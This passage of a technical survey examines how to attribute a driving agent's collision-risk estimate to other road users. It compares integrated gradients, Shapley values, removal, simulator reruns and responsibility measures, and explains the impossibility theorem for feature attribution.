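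w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive w marks an object that raises the value of the chosen action, such as food, and a negative w marks one that lowers it, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. They say the method needs 2k runs of the network for k objects, but k + 1 are enough because the value of the unchanged screen is the same each time. The method explains only the chosen action, so it avoids the problem of summing over actions. It measures the effect of removing an object, which differs from the object's share of integrated gradients, as the next section explains.

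The software has to find an object before it can score it. Li and colleagues made small template images of each type of object by hand and searched the screen for matches. On 100 labelled images from each of five games, every match was correct, but the search found only 96% of the objects in the best cases and 88% in Riverraid. An object that the search misses gets no score, even if the network depends on it heavily.

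The maps could show what an agent had overlooked. Li and colleagues compared two agents on 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man screens, and the agents chose the same action on 98% of them. On one screen where they disagreed, a ghost was to the left of Pac-Man and one agent moved left, towards it. That agent's map highlighted the food on the left but not the ghost. In a risk estimator, this kind of finding would matter most, but we can't tell from one screen picked from the disagreements how often the maps reveal such errors.

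Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested whether the maps help people. In their main experiment, 40 participants watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man and predicted the next move. Half of them then saw the last frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as object saliency maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the saliency map group 58.0%, a difference that was not significant.

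Results differed greatly between scenes. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected the cherry, while 60% of those with maps correctly predicted the dots. In another scene, the screenshots worked better. The group with maps was also at a disadvantage, because the maps did not show the walls or what the objects were. SafeDQN's picture keeps the road and traffic visible and adds the scores as colours. This may be easier to use, but nobody has tested it with viewers.

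*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later user study that compared object maps with reward decomposition, which splits an action's predicted value by the type of reward it comes from, and with a combination of the two. SafeDQN with per-car scores is a combination of this kind, because its separate networks for risk and utility divide the value by type and integrated gradients divides the risk by car.

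SafeDQN's designers know which five entries of the observation vector belong to which car, so adding up a car's shares requires no templates to find the car and cannot miss one that is in the vector. Lin and colleagues defend such hand-designed inputs against the view that a network should learn from raw data. They think explanations drawn on top of pixels require subjective interpretation and may not correspond to concepts that people use. They add that meaningful features already exist in many applications or are affordable to obtain.

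For driving, the difficulty is mostly in perception. SUMO, the simulator, supplies the exact position and speed of every car within the radius. A real vehicle would have to detect the other cars with cameras or other sensors, and its software could miss one, as the template search did in Riverraid. The risk network would then receive no data about that car, so attributing Q_C to the observation vector would neither include the car nor reveal the mistake.

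## Which other agent matters: dependence, removal and responsibility

A viewer who sees one bright orange car in a picture of traffic may take it for the car that the risk estimate depends on, the car whose absence would lower the estimate, or the car whose driver is causing the danger. These can be different cars. Suppose that car B cuts in sharply ahead of car A, A brakes, and the ego car is right behind A. The estimate may depend almost entirely on A, which is close and slowing down. B's driver caused the danger, but the observation vector describes B only as a car further ahead, so B's share of the attribution could be near zero.

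Integrated gradients measures how much the risk estimate depends on another agent, but only relative to a baseline. An analyst has to remove a car to find out what its absence would change. Judging a driver's conduct requires comparing it with something else the driver could have done.

### Two close cars and three sets of scores

Let A and B be the closeness of two cars, where 0 stands for an absent car and 1 for a car about to hit the ego car. Suppose the risk estimate is the larger of the two:

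risk = max(A, B)

With A = 1 and B = 0.9, the estimate is 1. Three methods score the cars as follows:

| Method | Car A | Car B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removing one car at a time | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

On the straight line from the baseline, A is always larger than B, so the estimate rises only through A and integrated gradients gives A all of the attribution. This correctly identifies which car sets the estimate, but removing A would not remove the risk, because B alone produces an estimate of 0.9.

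Removal sets one car's closeness to 0 and leaves the other car in place. Removing A lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.9, and removing B leaves it at 1, so their scores are 0.1 and 0. Each score is correct for the removal of one car, but together they account for only a tenth of the risk. If both cars had a closeness of 1, both scores would be 0, and a viewer who took 0 to mean "harmless" would overlook two cars that are each about to hit the ego car.

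The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the cars can be added. If A comes first, A gets 1 and B gets 0. If B comes first, B gets 0.9 and A gets 0.1. The averages, 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, show how much each car adds without assuming that the other is already there. They are fair to B, but no single change to the scene would lower the estimate by 0.45.

The three methods agree if the network adds up the cars' risks and the baseline represents absence. They disagree in another way if the danger arises only when both cars are present. With risk = A × B, the estimate is 0.9, and removing either car lowers it by 0.9, so the removal scores add up to twice the estimate. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each car 0.45. Comparing the removal total with the estimate is a quick check for interactions. A total far below the estimate suggests that either car alone would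 produce much of the same risk, and a total far above it suggests that the cars are dangerous together.

For SafeDQN with ten cars in range, the check takes eleven runs of the risk network. As with the empty-road baseline, the analyst has to know which values stand for an absent car.

### Following the recorded drive

Integrated gradients attributed the whole risk to A because the straight-line path brings both cars closer in proportion. In *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020) instead use what actually happened as the path. They train teams of agents that share one reward in battles in the computer game StarCraft II. A central network estimates the team's future reward, Q_tot, from all the agents' observations and actions, and the training procedure must divide this estimate among the agents. Each agent's credit is the sum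 of the shares attributed to its own observation and action entries, much like SafeDQN's per-car saliency. This credit becomes the training target for that agent's network.

Yang and colleagues object to the zero baseline and the straight line because features do not change that way in an episode. Their path runs through the recorded states from the current step t to the last step T, with a straight line between each pair of neighbouring steps. Their baseline is the final state, where Q_tot is 0 because no action follows. If x_t stands for all observations and actions at step t, then

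Q_tot(x_t) = [Q_tot(x_t) − Q_tot(x_{t+1})] + [Q_tot(x_{t+1}) − Q_tot(x_{t+2})] + … + [Q_tot(x_{T−1}) − Q_tot(x_T)]

The intermediate values cancel, and the last value is 0. Integrated gradients divides each bracket among the entries, and the agents' credits add up to Q_tot by completeness.

This path would avoid most of the phantom scenes that a zero baseline creates, since the cars stay where cars really drove, but it also makes the explanation depend on later events. In the example, car A might turn off first and then car B, leaving an empty road. The path runs backwards from the end, so B's closeness rises to 0.9 before A's rises to 1, and B gets 0.9 while A gets 0.1. If B had turned off first, A would have got 1 and B nothing. The estimate and the scene at step t are the same in both drives, but the ranking of the cars is reversed. The Shapley value averages these two results, one for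 each order of adding the cars.

That may be acceptable for crediting a team, where the aim is to reward agents for what followed, but it is odd as an explanation of an estimate the network made before any of it happened. The method also has practical limits for SafeDQN, starting with the fact that it works only after the drive is over. If the drive ended in a crash, an accurate Q_C would be close to 1 in the last recorded scene, so the baseline would be a high-risk scene. If a slot in the vector switches from one car to another between two steps, the line between those steps still runs through positions that no car occupied.

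Yang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the StarCraft tasks. These results support using the credits as a training signal, but the credits could work well for training without being the best description of what the central network computes.

### Attention to other road users

Some driving networks have attention layers, which combine pieces of input, called tokens, using weights that the network computes for each situation. The weights add up to 1, so one can read off the share given to other road users, and this share looks like a measure of their importance.

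In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) studied agents trained in V-Max, a framework for learning to drive in recorded traffic. Of the 280 input tokens, 40 describe the eight nearest road users over five time steps. For each of 50 scenarios, they compared the attention on those 40 tokens with a collision risk calculated from the time to collision. In the 31 scenarios where the risk varied enough, the average rank correlation was +0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.44). Pooling all time steps gave only +0.09, because the general levels of risk and attention differ between scenarios. Controlling for the number of road users nearby hardly changed the correlation.

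They also report that when risk was high, attention to other road users rose by 77%, from 3.9% to 6.8% of the total. This figure comes from the 16 scenarios with a correlation above 0.3, so it covers only scenarios they had selected for showing the effect.

Reward design clearly changed where the agents' attention went. An agent rewarded for following its route put 33.5% of its attention on the route's waypoints and 4.2% on other road users. An agent whose reward had additional terms, including a penalty for a short time to collision, put 16.4% on waypoints and 5.6% on other road users. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that the penalty creates a habit of watching other cars even when nothing is wrong. The evidence for this is weaker, because the agent with the penalty paid more attention in calm phases in 16 of 26 scenarios, and a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 26 tosses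 about one time in six. The average gap of 151% leaves out the ten scenarios where the effect was missing or reversed.

These results do not rank individual cars, because the study sums the attention on all of them. The total could be split by car, with five tokens for each, but the weights have no sign and show only how strongly a layer draws on a token, not what the rest of the network does with it. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say they are studying what the network represents and do not claim to explain its decisions. SafeDQN's networks have two plain layers each, so they have no attention weights to examine.

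### A separate estimate for each road user

A model that estimates a separate risk for each car avoids the problem of dividing one estimate among several. *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues, 2021) predicts a separate collision risk between the ego vehicle and each other road user. The input describes only that pair, including distance, relative speed, time to collision and how fast the other vehicle grows in the field of view. The models are decision trees and random forests (averages of many trees), trained on driving data recorded by Lyft.

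They predict a score based on how far apart the two will be in 1, 3 or 5 seconds. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres turns the distance into a score that is high near zero and small beyond 10 metres. The random forests explained 92% of the variance in this score at one second, 79% at three seconds and 75% at five. Single trees explained 51%, 45% and 37%.

A picture coloured with these scores would need no baseline or attribution, but it would show proximity more than danger. A car waiting three metres away in the next lane of a queue has a high score although nobody is about to crash. Some dangers also depend on more than one other agent. If A is dangerous only because B blocks the way out, a model that receives A without B can't represent that danger.

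Nahata and colleagues explain each risk estimate by dividing it among features of a pair of cars, not among cars. In one example the predicted risk is 0.49. According to their method, it would drop below 0.3 if the other vehicle drove faster than 6.8 metres per second, among other conditions. They set its speed to 7 and got 0.26, which makes sense because that vehicle would pull away. However, the input also contains the relative speed and the time to collision, and if those kept their old values, the test used a combination of values that cannot occur.

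### Removing road users from video

The most direct way to test the effect of a car's absence is to delete the car and run the model again. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020) applies this idea to driving videos. It defines a risk object as one that influences what the driver does, so a pedestrian for whom the driver stops is a risk object even if a collision was never likely. The model receives about one second of video and predicts whether the driver will go or stop. When it predicts "stop", the method deletes one road user at a time, masking its pixels in every frame and removing it from the list of tracked objects. The method then identifies the risk object as the road user whose deletion gives the highest confidence in "go".

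The model also had to learn what scenes with a missing object look like. During training, the researchers deleted random objects from scenes in which the driver kept going, assuming the driver would still have kept going without them. They then compared the method's answers with the objects people had labelled as the reason for stopping. An answer counted as correct if its box sufficiently overlapped the labelled one.

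| Reason for stopping | Test frames | Correct, no deletions in training | Correct, deletions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 31.6% | 47.1% |
| Congestion | 99 | 91.9% | 92.9% |

The high figure for congestion is less impressive because the car straight ahead is usually the one that made the driver stop. The simplest model in the comparison also reached 88%. In the other scenarios the method missed the labelled object more than half the time. Removal measures exactly how the model's output changes, and the model may have predicted "stop" for a different reason than the driver had, so these misses don't show that removal misdescribes the model.

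Sometimes the label and the removal score conflict, although both are reasonable. Li, Chan and Chen describe a driver who stops behind another car at a red light. People label the car ahead as the cause, but without it the driver would still have stopped for the light. Either the car or the light is enough to make the driver stop, so removing only one changes nothing, as with the two close cars.

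Suman and Bera (2020), in *RAIST*, adopt the same rule in a model that also represents how road users influence each other, and they call the rule "simplistic". They use it only when the model is confident that the driver will stop, and intend it for scenes where one road user has a particularly strong influence. *DROID* (2021) also selects the object whose deletion gives the highest "go" score. This rule always selects an object, even if no deletion changes the prediction, because one of the scores has to be the highest. For a safety review, it would be better to report the size of the change as well, and to say so when it is near zero for every object.

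### When the neighbours do not matter at all

Every score so far helps to rank cars, but a ranking always puts some car first, even if the network ignores all of them. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict where a pedestrian or vehicle will go next from its own past movement and that of its neighbours, and found that some nearly ignored the neighbours. The developers of several such models had attributed the models' success partly to reasoning about interactions.

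To test the claim, Makansi and colleagues computed Shapley values with the neighbours as players. The models represent a scene as a graph that connects the target to each neighbour, so they removed a neighbour by cutting its connection. This way, they didn't have to choose input values to represent an absent car. For the target's own past, they used a stationary target as the baseline.

They attributed the model's prediction error rather than its output, so a neighbour gets a high score only if information about it makes the prediction more accurate. They then averaged the highest neighbour score in each scene over all scenes. When scores are noisy, taking the highest makes neighbours look more useful than they are, which makes a finding of no interaction less likely.

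Yet on three standard datasets, two with mostly pedestrians and cyclists and one recorded for autonomous driving, they found that the models relied on the target's own past and did not use the neighbours. On a sports dataset, where players constantly respond to each other, the models made some use of the neighbours. The architecture could therefore learn interactions, but the standard datasets provided little training signal for doing so.

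Other cars are more relevant to a risk estimator, because a crash in SafeDQN's simulator involves one. The estimator might still get most of its accuracy from the ego car's own entries, which a picture of the other cars leaves out. The method of Makansi and colleagues could reveal this. An analyst would measure the error of Q_C against the average discounted cost of simulated drives and divide that error among the cars. The result could differ from an attribution of Q_C itself, because a car that wrongly raises the estimate has a large share of it but increases the error.

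They also suggest adding a neighbour from another scene or time. This neighbour does not affect the target's future, so its score should be near zero. In traffic, a car on a road that never meets the ego car's road would be a similar control.

### Rerunning the scene without a car

Deleting a car's five numbers from the vector leaves all the others unchanged, which is unrealistic if the question is what traffic would have been like without that car. Suppose a slow car A is holding up car B. With A deleted, the vector still shows B moving slowly some way back, with an open road ahead of it. If A had never been there, the other cars and the agent would have driven differently. B would have been faster and perhaps much closer to the ego car.

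The better way to test what agent A's absence would have changed is to rerun the scene in a simulator. The analyst goes back a few seconds, removes A, lets everyone else drive on, and looks at the risk estimate at the original moment. The result can differ from that of deleting A's entries from the input vector, which is the better test of what the network depends on. Suppose the original estimate was 0.30. Deleting A's entries lowers it to 0.10, so they account for 0.20 of the original estimate. In the rerun, B closes the gap and the estimate is 0.25, so A's presence in traffic raised it by only 0.05.

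The analyst must choose how far back to start a rerun. Going back one second leaves the other cars little time to react, while going back a minute may produce traffic that doesn't resemble the original. The simulator's drivers also have to react as real ones would. Because SafeDQN's scenarios are heavily randomised, a comparison needs many runs with and without the car. Shapley values for ten cars would take about 100,000 simulated drives, at 100 runs for each of the 1,024 possible groups, unless the analyst samples only some of the orders in which cars are added.

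*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines reruns with sampled Shapley values to divide a team's result among its agents. The method changes what one agent does, simulates how the others respond, and compares the outcomes. It also computes a synergy index, meant to show how much of the result comes from the agents acting together. Weinberg tested the method in four scenarios, spanning cooperative, competitive and mixed settings, and reports an average computing time of 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor.

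Weinberg says MACIE attributes outcomes accurately, citing a mean absolute attribution of 5.07 and a standard deviation below 0.05. The small standard deviation is evidence that the scores are repeatable, while the mean depends on the units of the reward. Neither number shows that the credit went to the right agents. Testing that would require scenarios where the right answer is known. MACIE also divides up the outcome of a run, so it can't show which cars a risk network relied on for its estimate.

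### Responsibility as avoidable risk

Even a perfect rerun without an agent doesn't show who is at fault. Removing a legally parked car lowers the risk of hitting it, but its owner did nothing wrong. A more suitable comparison keeps the car in the scene and changes what its driver does.

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, define responsibility in this way for automated vehicles that learn to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. A vehicle is responsible for the risk that it could have avoided by acting more safely, including risk to others. The calculation has four steps:

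1. For each action that vehicle k could take, a learned model simulates eight possible futures, five time steps long, for k itself and for each other automated vehicle.
2. A second network estimates the safety cost of each future. The tail risk of the action is the average of the two worst of the eight.
3. A safe reference policy shifts the vehicle's current policy towards low-risk actions, by multiplying each action's probability by e^(−β × tail risk) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Teng and colleagues set β to 1.
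4. The vehicle's responsibility is the tail risk of the action it took minus the average tail risk under the reference policy, or 0 if the difference is negative.

The full formula weights this excess by how strongly k influences each affected vehicle and averages it over the episode. It sets negative values to zero separately for each affected vehicle, so a driver cannot make up for endangering one vehicle by protecting another.

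Suppose a vehicle can brake, with a tail risk of 0.2, or keep its speed, with a tail risk of 1.2, and currently does each half the time. The reference policy brakes with probability 0.73, which gives an average tail risk of 0.47. A vehicle that keeps its speed has a responsibility of 1.2 − 0.47 = 0.73, and one that brakes has none. If both actions were equally risky, either would have a responsibility of 0, as it should when the driver has no safer option.

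Because the reference policy stays close to the vehicle's own habits, the definition would give a habitually reckless driver less blame than a usually careful one for the same action. If the vehicle normally keeps its speed 95% of the time, the reference policy still does so with probability 0.87, and the responsibility for the same action drops to 0.13. This matters less in training, where the definition is used to improve a policy in small steps. For judging an accident, the reference should be a standard that applies to everyone.

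Teng and colleagues report that their method crashed in 4.7% of episodes in simulated heavy traffic, compared with 10.7% for the best of seven other methods. When responsibility was spread evenly over the vehicles, the crash rate was 6.7%, a difference within the variation between three test runs. The average speed fell much more clearly, from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second. Assigning responsibility individually seems mainly to have kept harmless vehicles from being slowed down. As with the StarCraft agents, better driving is only indirect evidence that credit or blame was assigned to the right agents.

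Another of their experiments, on influence rather than blame, has a known answer. Vehicle B sometimes copies A, C sometimes copies B, and a hidden preference shared by all three often determines what they do. This preference represents something like congestion ahead, which makes several drivers brake without any of them causing it. When copying happened 20% of the time, the method found both true influences and almost never reported a false one. Weaker influence among vehicles that react to the same thing is hard to distinguish from none. When copying happened 10% of the time, the method still found the true influences in over 90% of cases, but it also reported that A influences C directly in 68% and that C influences B in 57%.

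For SafeDQN's own agent, the avoidable risk is the risk estimate for the chosen action minus the estimate for the safest one. The same calculation for another driver would need a list of that driver's options and an estimate of where each one leads. Q_C has outputs only for the ego car's actions, so even an accurate attribution of Q_C can't provide this information.

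## What a complete attribution cannot say about small changes

Even if the software computes the shares exactly, a positive share for a crossing car's speed does not mean that the risk estimate would fall if the car drove a little slower.

Two risk functions of a single input show why. Let x be the speed of a car approaching a junction from the side, scaled so that 0 means stationary. The first function is f1(x) = x. The second, f2, equals 1.5x up to x = 0.4 and then falls with a slope of −1.

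| Speed x | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 (the real scene) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 in the real scene, so integrated gradients gives the speed a share of 0.5 in both. But raising the speed to 0.6 raises f1 and lowers f2.

The shape of f2 is plausible for a collision risk. A stationary car never enters the ego car's path, a fairly slow one arrives at the same moment as the ego car, and a faster one clears the junction before the ego car arrives. If the car slows from 0.5 to 0.4, the risk rises to 0.6. The risk drops below 0.5 only if the speed drops below 1/3. The share of 0.5 correctly measures the effect of stopping the car altogether, but it doesn't show the effect of smaller changes in speed.

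### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; final version in PNAS, January 2024) that this problem affects every complete and linear attribution method. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value.

An attribution can serve as evidence in a test. Someone sees the shares for a scene and has to decide between two claims about the network, such as "the output rises if this entry increases slightly" and "the output falls if this entry increases slightly". Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity is the probability of answering "falls" when it does fall. Each is a worst-case figure, the lowest probability over all networks in the class that behave in the given way.

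A perfect test has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1, for a total of 2. Guessing "rises" with probability 0.9, without using the network, gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. The total for such guessing is 1 whatever probability is used. By the theorem, no test based only on a complete and linear attribution can have a total above 1, however it uses the shares.

The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough. It must contain functions that behave in either way near the scene and can still take different shapes further away. Neural networks meet this condition easily. A single ReLU unit is enough to turn a straight line into f2:

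f2(x) = 1.5x − 2.5 × ReLU(x − 0.4)

The idea of the proof is to change how the network behaves near the scene without changing any share. For integrated gradients, it goes as follows:

1. Take any network F whose output rises when entry i increases slightly from its value in the scene.
2. Choose a function h that depends only on entry i. It is 0 at the baseline value and 0 at the value in the scene, but it falls steeply as it passes through the second of these points.
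3. Add the two. If h falls steeply enough, the output of F + h falls where the output of F rises.
4. Compute the attribution of h. By completeness, the shares add up to 0 − 0 = 0. The other entries never affect h and get 0, so entry i also gets 0.
5. By linearity, the attribution of F + h is the attribution of F plus a list of zeros.

The two networks therefore have identical attributions, so any test based only on attributions must return "rises" with the same probability p for both. The test is right with probability p for F and 1 − p for F + h, and these probabilities add up to 1. In the junction example, h is f2 − f1, which increases to 0.2 at x = 0.4 and returns to 0 at x = 0.5.

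Extra information of the same kind does not help. The function h is 0 at both ends of the path, so F and F + h also return the same estimates for the baseline and for the scene. More steps along the path only make the shares more exact. Computing integrated gradients from ten different baselines leaves the same problem, because h can be 0 at all ten baseline values.

The proof needs some distance between the baseline and the scene, so that h can leave 0 and return. If the baseline differs from the scene only by the small change in question, the shares add up to exactly the effect of that change. But running the network on both inputs gives this effect without any attribution.

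### What the worst case means

The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee that the sign of a share gives the right direction without knowing more about the network than its attributions. Because the theorem concerns the worst network in a class, a single badly behaved network is enough to give a test a poor score. The theorem therefore does not imply that signs are wrong half of the time for networks that people actually train.

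How much this matters depends on whether trained networks bend between the baseline and the scene as f2 does. There might be little reason for an image classifier to bend this way, but there often is for a risk estimator, because two cars collide only if they reach the same place at the same time, and arriving earlier or later can both be safe.

### Whether the theorem covers scores for cars

SafeDQN calculates each car's saliency by adding the shares of the five entries that describe that car. The sum contains no information that isn't in the full list of shares, so if the list doesn't show how the estimate responds to a small change, the per-car saliency doesn't either.

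An analyst may also ask about the car as a whole, for instance whether the estimate would fall if the car were a metre further away. That change affects several entries at once. An appendix to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* treats groups of features, and the argument also works for a car. The car's score is the share it would get as a single input, and these scores are complete and linear too. We can add to the estimate a function h of the car's distance that is 0 at the baseline and in the scene. This leaves the car's score the same, but we can choose h so that moving the car a metre further away raises the estimate instead of lowering it.

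A car can have a score of +0.30 whether moving it away would lower or raise the network's risk estimate. Explaining the difference between two actions instead of the sum over eight has the same problem, because that difference is also an output with a complete and linear attribution.

### Simple polynomials and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem occurs even for simple polynomials, not only for strangely shaped functions. For these polynomials, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. The result requires a condition on the baseline that rules out a baseline of all zeros, so it does not apply directly to SafeDQN.

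A calculation with a zero baseline gives a similar result. Suppose the risk is ax + bx² and the scene is x = 1. The share of x is a + b, and the slope at the scene is a + 2b. With a = 3 and b = −2, the share is +1 and the slope is −1. If we draw a and b from the same normal distribution centered on 0, the signs disagree in about 10% of cases. If the second term is instead bx¹⁰, which bends more sharply near the scene, the signs disagree in about 22%.

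The researchers also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets, and examined 20 examples. The first task was to tell which way to change a feature to move the output in a desired direction. The second was to tell whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. Anyone can check the answers to both by changing the feature and running the network.

Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. On simple tables of data, three other methods could do better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over copies of the input with added noise) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). None of the methods did well on images.

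The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete, which is also why it was a poor way to divide up a prediction. At x = 0.5 the gradient of f2 is −1, which correctly shows that a slightly slower car is more dangerous. But the gradient is only reliable for small changes to the scene. If the car slows to 0.1, extrapolating from the gradient gives a risk of 0.9, while f2 is 0.15.

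Twenty examples is a small sample, and none of the networks estimated the collision risk of a driving agent. Still, the results show that integrated gradients can also perform poorly on these tasks when the function was not built for a proof. SafeDQN's observation vector resembles tabular data more than an image, so local methods might do better on it too.

More recent measurements suggest that the direction of a feature's effect and the feature's importance need separate tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model and compares the scores with the effects of intervening on those features. The rankings disagreed with the measured effects. Scores computed for individual examples gave the direction of an effect better than scores computed over the whole dataset. They also seemed to identify important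 features better, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how active each feature was.

### Changing the input and running the network again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For the crossing car, the analyst lowers its speed entry by the chosen amount, runs the risk network again and compares the two estimates. The difference is the exact effect of that change on this network's estimate for this scene.

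SafeDQN's network returns the estimates for all eight actions in one run, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of actions:

| Question about the estimates | Inputs | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Would they fall if car A drove 2 m/s slower? | the scene, and the scene with A slower | 2 |
| What if A and B both slowed down? | the scene, A slower, B slower, both slower | 4 |
| Which way do they move with each of ten cars' speeds? | the scene, and each car slower and faster | 21 |
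| Which way do they move with each of 50 entries? | the scene, and each entry lower and higher | 101 |
| What about every combination of ten cars that are slower, unchanged or faster? | all combinations | 59,049 |

Even the last row is feasible. With a 100-entry observation vector, one run of a network with two layers of 256 units takes about 93,000 multiplications, so running all the combinations takes about 5.5 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Three values for each of 50 entries would make about 10^24 combinations, too many for any computer to run, so broader questions require sampling.

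An analyst can test whether the estimate depends on car A's behaviour at all by making random changes to A and answering "yes" if any of them moves the estimate by more than a chosen amount. If at least 10% of possible changes would do so, 29 random changes will include one with a probability of 95%. If at least 1% would, it takes 299. If none would, the analyst never answers "yes". With 29 changes, the test therefore has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 1 for every possible network. These add up to 1.95, while the theorem limits attribution tests to a total of 1. The number of runs does not depend on how many entries the vector has.

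The changed input has to describe a possible scene. A car's speed can change while everything else stays the same, but moving a car changes both its position and its distance. The fourth row of the table doesn't account for this, so it includes vectors that describe impossible scenes. The amount of change also has to go through the same scaling as the original data, because a step of 0.1 in a scaled entry has no obvious meaning on the road.

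Another advantage of moving the car consistently is that it has the same effect on any two networks that agree on all possible scenes. Feature rankings can lack this stability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking decides between every pair. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. SafeDQN's redundant distance entry allows this, so a ranking that describes each network correctly could change from one training run to the next.

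*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) develops direct evaluation into a method for lending. Lenders often use SHAP or LIME to tell rejected applicants which features mattered most to the decision. For some of those features, no change the applicant could make would alter the decision, and some decisions cannot be changed at all. A feature's responsiveness score is the probability that a person reaches the desired prediction by changing that feature.

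For a driving agent, the desired prediction could be a risk estimate below 0.05. The score for the ego car's speed would be the fraction of its achievable speeds that bring the estimate below 0.05. Because the agent does not control other cars' speeds, their scores would instead show how much the risk depends on what other drivers do.

Direct evaluation can miss two cars that are each enough to make the estimate high, just as removing one car at a time can. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* warns against the same mistake in language models, where deleting one feature can shift activity to many others. Direct evaluation also covers only the questions an analyst thinks to ask, so an attribution can still help by suggesting what to check.

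### Models with a limited shape

The theorem does not cover classes of models too simple to contain both F and F + h, such as linear models. In a linear model, each entry has a constant slope, and its share is that slope times its difference from the baseline. Dividing the share by that difference gives the slope, and therefore the exact effect of any change in the entry.

Even then, the sign of the share can mislead. Suppose a relative speed has a slope of 0.4 and a scaled value of −0.5. Its share with a zero baseline is −0.2, but raising the relative speed raises the risk. SafeDQN's entries run from −1 to 1, so this can happen often. Per-car saliency adds the five shares together, so the analyst can no longer correct the sign by dividing each share by its difference from the baseline.

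For models between linear ones and arbitrary networks, how much an attribution can tell us about small changes depends on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose the slope of a function of one input can change by at most β per unit of x. Then the slope at the scene differs from the average slope along the path by at most β times half the path's length. With a share of 0.5 and a path of length 0.5, the average slope is 1. If β is 2, the slope at the scene is at least 0.5, so it has the same sign as the share. No such limit holds for the function f2, because its slope jumps from 1.5 to −1 at a single point.

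In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out which limits are enough for several methods. They start with all functions in a class that match the model's output at a given input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less able than the starting set to fit random labels at random points. If they can fit them just as well, the explanation gives no useful information about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

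By this definition, a gradient is informative about linear functions, but not about linear functions with tiny, steep ripples or about differentiable functions in general, even if their steepness is limited. It becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth, given enough test points, but uninformative about trees of unlimited depth. This remains true for models that add up a separate function of each feature, even though SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly. Knowing what a feature contributes at one value puts almost no limit on what it contributes at others.

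A second remedy adds to the explanation and leaves the model unchanged. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative about any function of limited steepness if it comes with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within some distance of the input. They have no result for integrated gradients and expect that it might behave differently, because its path covers more of the input space. The argument with h settles the narrower question of direction, but not whether integrated gradients is informative in their broader sense.

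A limit of this kind also helps in choosing a baseline. Geiger and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far an attribution can be from the one computed with a perfect counterfactual baseline, provided that the gradient changes slowly and is never too steep. The bound shrinks as the baseline gets closer to that counterfactual. A closer baseline can still give a worse attribution in a particular case, because the bound only limits the largest possible error.

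A collision estimator is unlikely to satisfy such limits. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, and the sensitivity of SafeDQN's estimators to small variations, mentioned earlier, suggests steep slopes. An accurate risk estimate stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot remain steep over a large change in input. Developers could train a smoother network, but the true risk can change abruptly around the point where a car can only just stop in time. A smoother estimate would be easier to explain but might be less accurate around that point.

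### The question that integrated gradients does answer

Integrated gradients still does what it was designed to do. It divides the difference between two outputs among the entries, and in the junction example it does so correctly for both functions. The theorem depends on this, because completeness makes the two attributions equal. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from the effect of changing a feature, and they regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

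An analyst can bring the two questions closer together by choosing a specific alternative as one end of the path. For instance, the baseline could be the real scene and the input the same scene with cars A and B both half as dangerous. Suppose the risk is A × B and both are 1 in the real scene. The risk then falls from 1 to 0.25, and integrated gradients splits the change of −0.75 equally, giving each car −0.375.

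*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) presents a method that explains such a change between two specified inputs and, unlike integrated gradients, separates out the interactions. Here, halving either car alone lowers the risk by 0.5, for a sum of −1. The interaction is +0.25, because halving one car leaves less risk to remove by halving the other. The equal shares of −0.375 don't show this interaction, but four runs of the network are enough to calculate it.

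## Tests of stability and faithfulness

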